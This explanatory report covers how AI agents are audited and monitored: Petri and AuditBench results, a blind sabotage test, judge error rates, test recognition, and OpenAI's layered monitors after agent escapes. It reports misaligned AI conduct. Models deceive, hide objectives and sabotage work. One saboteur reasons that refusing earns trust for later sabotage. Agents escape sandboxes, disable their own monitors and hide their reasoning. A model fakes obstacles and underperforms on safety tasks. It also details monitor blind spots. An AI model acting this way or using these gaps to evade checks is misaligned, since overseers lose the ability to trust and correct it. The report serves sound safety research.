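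Bloom, another open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates a set of tests for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. Roughly, a company would use Petri to find out whether its agent does anything alarming, and Bloom to measure how often it shows a particular behaviour.

Automation saves a lot of time. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far models rely on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Rebuilding it in Petri took about 15 minutes. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, took over the tool's development in May 2026.

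### What a broad sweep finds

For Petri's release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, so that no single model's bias would decide the results. This produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 stood out for deceiving users, mostly in extreme scenarios.

In some transcripts, targets working as autonomous agents inside fictional organisations also tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Researchers read the transcripts from one target, Claude Sonnet 3.7, guessed at four possible causes and varied each in turn. Models were more likely to report when they had been acting on their own and when the organisation's leaders were involved. But some still reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects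 that these models respond partly to familiar story patterns, treating a secret memo as a sign of scandal. A reviewer who saw only the reporting rate would have drawn a different conclusion about the models' ethics.

Petri's scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, because they depend on an arbitrary mix of seed instructions.

The auditing agent can also make mistakes, which can make a target look safer than it is. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

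### Scoring auditing agents on hidden flaws

Researchers use planted flaws to measure how much an auditing agent misses. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise with human auditors, in which the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate without telling them what it was. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can do this exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

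An AI agent can play an auditing game repeatedly because each run starts fresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, presents three auditing agents.

The *investigator* could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside the target's network. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had an automated process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the investigators' failures were independent and the combining step always recognised a right answer, four investigators would have been enough to reach 43%. Running many did no better, so perhaps the investigators shared their mistakes, or the combining step missed right answers among the wrong ones. Anthropic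 found that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to finding the objective, but outside testers often have neither.

The *evaluation agent* writes, runs and analyses a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The *red-teaming agent* holds hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but this required a person to review many suspicious transcripts.

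The investigator's figures may overstate how well it performs, because the researchers developed it on the same game they used to score it. They also had only one hidden objective to test it on.

### AuditBench's 56 targets

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, making 56 models in total. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes only the specific tests it is given. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models to stop confessing to the behaviour when asked, and used a stronger method on half of them that also penalised confessions.

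The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

Three of the tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant. They make it continue a plain piece of text, write the user's next message, or continue a reply that the investigator has begun. The investigator could use these tools by itself or, in another version, have a second model write a varied batch of prompts for them.

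| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain-text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuing a begun reply, in batches | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three, without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and a set of ready-made Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

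The three tools made almost no difference until something other than the investigator operated them. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without batches. Honesty steering, which adjusts the target's internal numbers to make it more truthful, did harm because targets then confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

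The Petri transcripts helped the investigator find one behaviour but distracted it from another. In 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, it found that the target deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs by chat alone. But it found that the target withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60 by chat alone. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them. This was a hard test for Petri because its ready-made scenarios mostly concern dramatic sabotage, which wasn't among the planted behaviours.

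The target's training affected success as much as the tools did. Success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, so a test on that group alone would have favored them, but they lowered it slightly in both groups with the stronger training.

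### The flaws that auditing agents miss

Chat alone was enough to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these show up in ordinary replies. Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat alone, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the target had to write users' messages, it wrote messages in which users said they worked there. With that hint, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

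In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but misread it or didn't follow it up. Petri's summaries of one target described enthusiasm that grew over the conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy. For the models that cheated on coding tests, an interpretability tool picked up features about the format of programming competitions. The investigator asked some general questions about puzzles and coding but never tried the situation that would have exposed the cheating. This last failure is a particular concern for companies with coding agents.

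Sheshadri and colleagues tested investigators only on models with a planted behaviour, 56 in all. The success rate is therefore a kind of recall, and a generous one given the ten guesses allowed. An investigator could rank first even if it would also report hidden flaws in every model that had none.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller blind test of five models, two of which had no sabotage training. The other three were copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic, trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, as it would before a real release. Samuel Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

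He got all five right. Five models is a small sample, but random guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company at over 97%. For the healthy models he put it at under 50%, though he found some warning signs in them that he would have wanted to follow up.

Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The judge had correctly flagged most of the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but those findings disappeared when the system summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained more ordinary misbehaviour. Rare events also barely change an average. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst transcripts, which any company can do.

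None of the three models had learned to hide from an audit. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would prove it, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents investigate that kind of pattern effectively.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them with a short burst of training on one theme, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which this changed a small, readable part of the model's internals. A tendency that grew gradually over millions of training tasks might be spread much more thinly. Planted flaws may also be unnaturally obvious in the target's behavior. Some of the saboteurs' outputs included outright statements of intent, which Treutlein and colleagues suspect could be a side effect of how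 they had trained the models.

Planting flaws in models can also make the flaws harder to detect. In the sabotage test, the extra training left even the healthy models more erratic than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. A comparison with an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have exposed all three saboteurs by their average scores alone.

Flaws that nobody planted also complicate the scoring. One of the supposedly healthy models, while acting as a monitor, gave a false and misleading report. In a benchmark like AuditBench, an auditing agent that reported such a flaw would get no credit for finding a real problem, or would lose one of its guesses.

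Auditing agents have found flaws that nobody planted deliberately. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with finding behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card (the technical report published with the model), including a "spiritual bliss" state into which conversations drifted. These finds show that the method can work on real models, but not what share of a model's flaws it catches.

Tests with planted flaws are therefore better at ruling methods out than at showing that they work. If an audit's summary report misses a saboteur that doesn't try to hide, the company shouldn't rely on that summary to catch one that tries to hide. But a 58% success rate on planted flaws doesn't mean that 42% of natural flaws remain.

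### How judge errors distort a rate

Suppose the company runs its coding agent through 1,000 test scenarios and the judge model flags 40 transcripts as cheating. That is 4%, above the company's 3% limit, so the agent seems to have failed.

The judge makes mistakes, however. Say its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 2%, the same as the monitor's in the first section. One minus the false positive rate is called *specificity*, here 98%. The observed rate has two parts, the real cheating that the judge catches and the harmless work that it wrongly flags:

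observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%, so the agent is within the limit after all. About 20 of the 40 flags are false, and the judge missed about five real cases.

If the judge had flagged only 2% of the transcripts, the estimated true rate would be zero, because a judge with these error rates would flag 2% of innocent work. Below 2%, the formula gives a negative number, by chance or because the assumed error rates are wrong.

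Judge errors also make the differences between models look smaller. If a new version of the agent has an observed rate of 3%, it appears to cheat a quarter less often than the old one. The corrected rates are 1.3% for the new version and 2.6% for the old one, so the new version actually cheats half as often.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose engineers hand-label 200 harmless transcripts and the judge wrongly flags four, or 2%. With so few examples, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. At 0.5%, the agent's true cheating rate would be 4.4%. At 4% or more, there would be no evidence of cheating. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of 2,000 harmless transcripts instead, the plausible range for the cheating rate would narrow to roughly 1.7% to 3.3%, which still includes values above and below the limit. Uncertainty about the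 judge's recall would widen that range.

People can instead read all 40 flagged transcripts, which takes less work and removes the false positives. If they confirm 20, dividing by the recall gives an estimate of 20 / 0.8 = 25 cases, or 2.5%. The company still has to measure the recall, for example with planted cases.

### How well judges agree with people

Published measurements of judge models often compare them with one another. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the five judges tested, o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest possible score and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 showed signs of leniency towards OpenAI's models. If a judge's errors depend on which developer's model it is scoring, the company using the judge needs a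 separate error rate for each target model.

Two AI judges can agree and both be wrong, so comparing them with each other doesn't replace comparing them with people. Anthropic recommends checking the judge against transcripts that people have reviewed by hand, but doesn't report how often Petri's judges and human reviewers agree.

Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that a model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases on TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026. TASTE tests judgements about the merits of proposals for AI safety research. Deciding whether an agent deleted a test should be easier, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how reliable a model's safety verdicts are. Kumari also lists errors that Anthropic has identified in judge models, which can favour longer answers, overlook harmful information,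 or pass a dangerous answer because it comes with a warning.

Even a high agreement figure can mislead. If 2.6% of the coding agent's transcripts contain cheating, a judge that never flags cheating will agree with human reviewers 97.4% of the time. A company should ask for recall and specificity separately. It should also ask how often the human reviewers agreed with one another, which was a weak point in the expert check of LITMUS.

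### When the target recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the target behaves in a test as it would in real use. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The model said "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" during a test of political sycophancy that the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy".

A target that recognises tests may behave better in them, which makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic expected to have slightly underestimated behaviours such as self-preservation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the scenarios are least plausible. One of the saboteurs in the blind test showed how this could happen when an employee demanded that it release another model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the situation was a test and noted that refusing could earn it trust and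 more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused, and a judge that read only the reply would have rated it well.

In reports from 2026, developers treat models' ability to recognise tests as a growing problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, though still much less often than recent Claude models. This comparison counts only written remarks, so it would miss cases where a model recognised a test but left that out of its reasoning.

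The auditing agents have made it easy for models to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic compared messages that Petri's auditor wrote for its simulated users with real conversations. The auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people's and contained 5.8 times as many questions per message. In one scenario, the emails were dated 2024, which a model trained more recently could recognise as out of date.

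### Making tests more realistic

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to make models remark less often that they are being tested. A second model checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible, and people rewrote the seed instructions with more background and less obvious temptations. On Claude models, the rewritten instructions cut the rate of such remarks by a median of 21.7%, the checker by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned testing in 30% of transcripts would still do so in about 16%.

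As a side effect, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new tests. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had overlooked the temptation, because it now came later and had ordinary material around it. If a test is too subtle, a target can pass just by missing the temptation.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was the test. This method doesn't rely on the target's remarks. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked wrongly. The rate would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

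The experiment used five scenarios similar to the coding agent's, in which the target has to fix a bug, can't pass one of the tests and has been told not to change the tests. The win rate was 4.6% with environments invented by Petri. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and code.

The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated at about the same rate either way. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, but the uncertainty was large. Recognising a test may not affect this kind of cheating much. The tests, at 32.8%, may also not be realistic enough, since a cautious model might misbehave only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. Kissane and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, but 50 audits per condition are too few to show whether it is right.

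Adding real materials doesn't make every test realistic. In a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, because the situation itself looks like a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes rated real conversations as tests with high confidence, and it was most suspicious of the strange or harmful ones. A company therefore can't assume that every remark about being tested means the test was unrealistic, or that a model will never mistake a real conversation for a test.

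Tests can also start from real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose this as a complement to invented prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Most real conversations are uneventful, so evaluators have to choose which ones to examine. OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers, which are simple and need little compute, with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating.

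Choosing conversations this way helps find problems but doesn't show how common they are. If a classifier picks the 500 most suspicious of the coding agent's 10,000 daily sessions and 40 of those turn out to be bad, the company can't conclude that 8% of all sessions are bad. To estimate the real rate, it would also have to examine sessions that the classifier didn't pick.

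## AI systems that monitor AI agents at work

Once a company's coding agent starts merging code for real engineers, a monitor can observe how it behaves in ordinary work, without invented test situations. Ideally, the monitor catches problems while someone can still stop them.

### OpenAI's first monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort. Over five months, it caught every case that employees had reported on their own.

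When a monitor is tested on employees' reports, its recall covers only problems that people noticed without its help. An engineer will probably report an agent that deletes a test in front of them, but may never find out about one that makes a test slightly easier to pass. Catching every problem that employees report is therefore a minimum requirement for a monitor, and doesn't show how many less noticeable problems it missed.

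The monitor didn't cover agents that employees ran locally. It also covered only coding work, so it didn't help with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI wasn't monitoring for misalignment.

### From a cheap probe to a human responder

OpenAI expanded the system after July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

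Suppose the company copies this design for its coding agent. The agent can't get a login test to pass, so it takes a password from a settings file and uses it to open a customer database.

Layer 0 consists of *activation probes*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, as it works. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the words. In the simplest kind, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

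score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are weights that the probe learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the session. The agent has already computed its activations while working, so the probe adds very little computation.

A probe trained on examples may miss kinds of misbehaviour that the examples didn't include. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, which is why it does the random 5% recheck. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes, so the session with the stolen password would start at layer 1.

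Layer 1 is a model that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For internal coding and frontier training, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can work for hours within one turn, though, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In the example, the Layer 1 model detects the password and the database connection and flags the session.

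Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can read everything the coding agent has done, including work that has dropped out of the coding agent's context, and can write and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. It may find, for example, that an engineer gave permission to use the database three hours earlier, which would make this a false alarm. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that someone may have to stop, such as an agent entering a system without authorisation. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if nobody is in danger, such as an agent overstating how well its tests went.

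For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, system records and earlier incidents. This is the most valuable addition to the March design, because the other layers depend largely on the agent's own record of what it did. If the agent wrote that it only checked whether the database was online, but the network log shows it downloaded two gigabytes, the company should trust the log. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

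Checks run every 30 minutes and an alert takes another 15 to arrive, so the coding agent could have about 45 minutes with the database before anyone looks. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but copying a customer table might take two minutes. To prevent harm that fast, the company needs a control that acts beforehand, such as a database that rejects the password. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore places monitoring alongside sandboxing (keeping a model in an isolated environment), alignment and safeguards that block actions.

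The monitors are OpenAI models, so they often come from the same family as the agents they check. If a model judges work like its own more leniently, that leniency could affect several layers of oversight at once. According to Diario TI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

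### Anthropic's probes look for something else

Anthropic's probes also pass suspicious cases to a language model, but they are used to detect misuse, specifically people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's layers are used to detect agents that depart from their instructions.

Anthropic's system uses activations from every layer of the model and checks the user's message together with the reply. Google DeepMind built a similar system to guard against cyberattacks. It uses activations from a single middle layer and checks only the user's message. Existing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

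These results support using probes as a first screen, but they don't transfer easily to misbehaving agents. A person seeking help with a weapon can reword a request but can't retrain the model that processes it. A probe for misalignment monitors the activations of the model that may be misbehaving, and reinforcement learning keeps changing those activations. If training happens to favour a way of cheating that the probe doesn't detect, the model could come to evade the probe without intending to. Neither company tested for this in its work on misuse probes.

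Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is closer to the problem of the coding agent. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers didn't intend, such as deleting the test that fails. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect it. This is evidence that probes can detect an agent's misconduct as well as a user's, though it is the company's own result. A developer would still want to recheck the probes after each round of training.

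### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

The best-known result for OpenAI's expanded system comes from an incident that happened while the system wasn't running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated environment. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

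In OpenAI's later replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

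OpenAI produced both of these findings about itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out an unpaid independent investigation of how the agents behaved, but it did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. The replay still has some value because it showed that OpenAI's monitor detected a recorded attack of this size, which only a seriously flawed monitor would miss.

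The replay is much weaker evidence that anyone would have stopped the agents, because people at OpenAI had already seen some of the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. An internal team had noticed an agent using the board a month earlier.

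How quickly people respond to an alert also depends on the time of day. OpenAI's monitors still raise too many false alarms for every alert to wake someone. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can reach people at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation. If a similar escape triggered an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday and responders returned at 9 a.m. on Monday, the alert would wait 63 hours, about twice the lead time in the replay.

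An automatic pause would solve most of that problem. OpenAI is working on one that stops the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. If an agent escaped over a weekend, this would help far more than cutting the detection time from 30 minutes to 10.

### A real escape in September

The September breach, in which a model in training reached the live internet, is better evidence because the monitors were running and a responder picked up the alert within minutes. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment. The Tribune reports that the company halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

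This again comes from OpenAI's own account. The quick response may not be typical of the rest of the company, because it happened in frontier training, the only kind of work in which an alert can wake a responder at night.

Detecting one case doesn't show how many others the monitors missed, and OpenAI has had to search for them. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, the company is searching vast quantities of data to learn how far its agents' unauthorised access extended, which reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day. It has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. Some of that activity may have happened before the monitors covered it. Even so, a company with complete and reliable alerts from the time would have much less data to search now.

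### A million sessions in a day

The false alarms that keep OpenAI from waking its staff result mostly from the large number of sessions it monitors. Suppose a large developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a day, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage of monitoring catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A more careful second stage keeps 95% of the true alerts but only 2% of the false ones.

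| Sessions remaining | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

At five minutes a session, people would need about 840 hours to read everything the first stage flags in one day. The second stage cuts this to 24 hours, which three people could manage in a working day. If the remaining alerts were spread evenly over the day and night, there would still be one every five minutes, and seven out of ten are false.

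The developer could catch more harmful sessions by lowering the first stage's threshold. Suppose this raises recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 3%. After the second stage, people will see about 90 harmful sessions instead of 86, along with 600 harmless ones instead of 200. For each additional harmful session caught, they review about 84 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. It probably is for agents that break into other companies but not for agents that skip a formatting check.

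In the original setup, the first stage misses ten harmful sessions, which are among the 989,911 it didn't flag. If the developer sends a random 5% of the unflagged sessions to the second stage, as OpenAI does, the second stage has about 49,500 extra sessions to review, nearly five times as many as the first stage flagged. On average, this sample will include 0.5 of the ten missed sessions.

That is a poor return if the aim is to catch harmful sessions, but the sample also lets the developer estimate how many it is missing. Over 20 days, the first stage catches 1,800 harmful sessions. Suppose the random checks find ten more. Because they cover a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, the developer can estimate that the first stage missed 10 / 0.05 = 200 in total, which gives

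recall = 1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%.

Ten is a small count, and chance could easily have made it 5 or 18. The plausible range for recall is therefore roughly 83% to 95%, which is wide but much better than no estimate. The calculation also assumes that the later reviewers recognise every harmful session in the sample. If they never recognise a certain kind of sabotage, it will be missing from both the alerts and the estimate.

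### Measuring monitors on staged attacks

The rates in that example are invented. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description of its system doesn't include numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't put the real ones into the formula.

OpenAI measures its monitors using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and also lists audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming among its methods. As with other planted flaws, the catch rate on staged attacks is a fair way to compare two monitors but doesn't reliably predict how many real attacks either will stop. An audit of current traffic avoids this problem but takes a lot of effort for each harmful session it finds, as the random 5% in the example shows.

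METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

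METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Monitoring belongs mainly under opportunity, which concerns whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR didn't think the safeguards of early 2026 would reliably prevent a small attempt. The agents' limited abilities helped keep the risk down, and METR expected those abilities to grow substantially within months.

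This is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, and METR describes the exercise as a pilot. METR let the companies remove non-public information and withdraw without any announcement. The exercise predates the Hugging Face incident and the expanded monitors.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

Recall normally refers to the sessions that a monitor sees. To get the share of all harmful sessions that it catches, the developer has to multiply by coverage:

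overall recall = coverage × recall on covered sessions.

The two-stage system above catches 85.5% of the harmful sessions it receives. If a tenth of all sessions never reach it, and those sessions are as likely to be harmful as the rest, it catches about 77% of all harmful sessions (0.9 × 85.5%). That share is lower if an agent is more likely to misbehave where it isn't monitored.

Gaps in monitoring coverage have occurred in practice. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system as it was before the expansion and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring might have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifier coverage had lasted eleven months. If cases are spread evenly over two years, a classifier that catches 90% of them while it runs but is absent for 11 of the 24 months will catch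 about 49% overall, and even a perfect classifier with the same gap would catch only about 54%.

A coverage gap is also hard to notice from the alerts, because fewer alerts could mean either that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor has stopped receiving their sessions. The company with the coding agent could look for gaps with two checks that don't require an AI system. It could compare the number of sessions its agents ran each day with the number its monitor read, and it could send a planted bad session through every route an agent can use.

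In October 2026, OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring in two cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company's hazard analysis should therefore include the permission to change a monitor, with a constraint that only a person outside the agent's task can change one.

OpenAI monitors agents less thoroughly outside the company than inside it. A version of the system monitors external use of models that pass OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, when those models use tools. It covers only some types of request from software developers, and it may have less context when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to keep their data. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review flagged cases. The system can pause a conversation for the user to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.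 OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for these customers, warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't prove the agent acted against instructions. The guide tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions. A small company with no security team would probably benefit much less from these alerts than OpenAI does from its own.

A monitor can read a session and still miss a problem that is spread across many sessions. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, agents that edit their own activity logs, and the use of permitted tools for unintended purposes. The improvised message board at OpenAI is an example of coordination. A reviewer that reads one agent's transcript at a time might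 see only an agent leaving an odd note, and would have to put hundreds of transcripts together to see that the agents were working as a group. OpenAI's alignment reviewers compare reports across cases, and layer 3 draws on earlier incidents, which should help.

Arora also points out that a monitor needs a clear boundary to check against. An OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending found one route to the Australian Medicare website closed, so it tried another. Arora thinks a monitor should flag this. But agents are useful largely because they persist, and the coding agent tries another way dozens of times a day when a command fails. Unless someone has written down which barriers are deliberate, the monitor has to guess, and will either miss real intrusions or send people too many alerts about failed commands.

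### Monitoring the chain of thought

Monitors are much more effective when they can read an agent's reasoning. For example, if a coding agent merges a change that removes a login test, the change alone is ambiguous because engineers often remove outdated tests. But if the agent's chain of thought includes "this test will never pass, so I'll take it out and hope nobody checks", the monitor can easily tell that the removal was illegitimate.

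Monitoring an agent's reasoning only works if the agent writes down reasoning that is relevant to what it does. Training can weaken that connection. If a developer lowers the reward whenever the reasoning reveals cheating, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents doing the latter.

OpenAI therefore separates monitoring from reward. When a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the reward as it is and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitor also runs asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for the investigation. This keeps the model's reasoning visible to the monitor, but the model still gets its reward for cheating. If a coding agent gets full marks for deleting a test, and the marks stand, it will learn to delete more tests. The company has to repair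 the task so that deleting the test no longer earns a reward, which takes longer than changing a score. This still seems the better choice, because the company can't do much about cheating it no longer sees.

The separation isn't easy to maintain. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during some training, and says it is improving its internal processes to prevent a repeat.

There are signs that chains of thought are becoming less informative. Diario TI reports that OpenAI believes advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. He adds that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now if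 they read the actions as well as the reasoning, but he expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose most of its value.

A monitor can miss a problem even when the model isn't hiding anything. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. According to OpenAI's account in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors didn't flag the behaviour.

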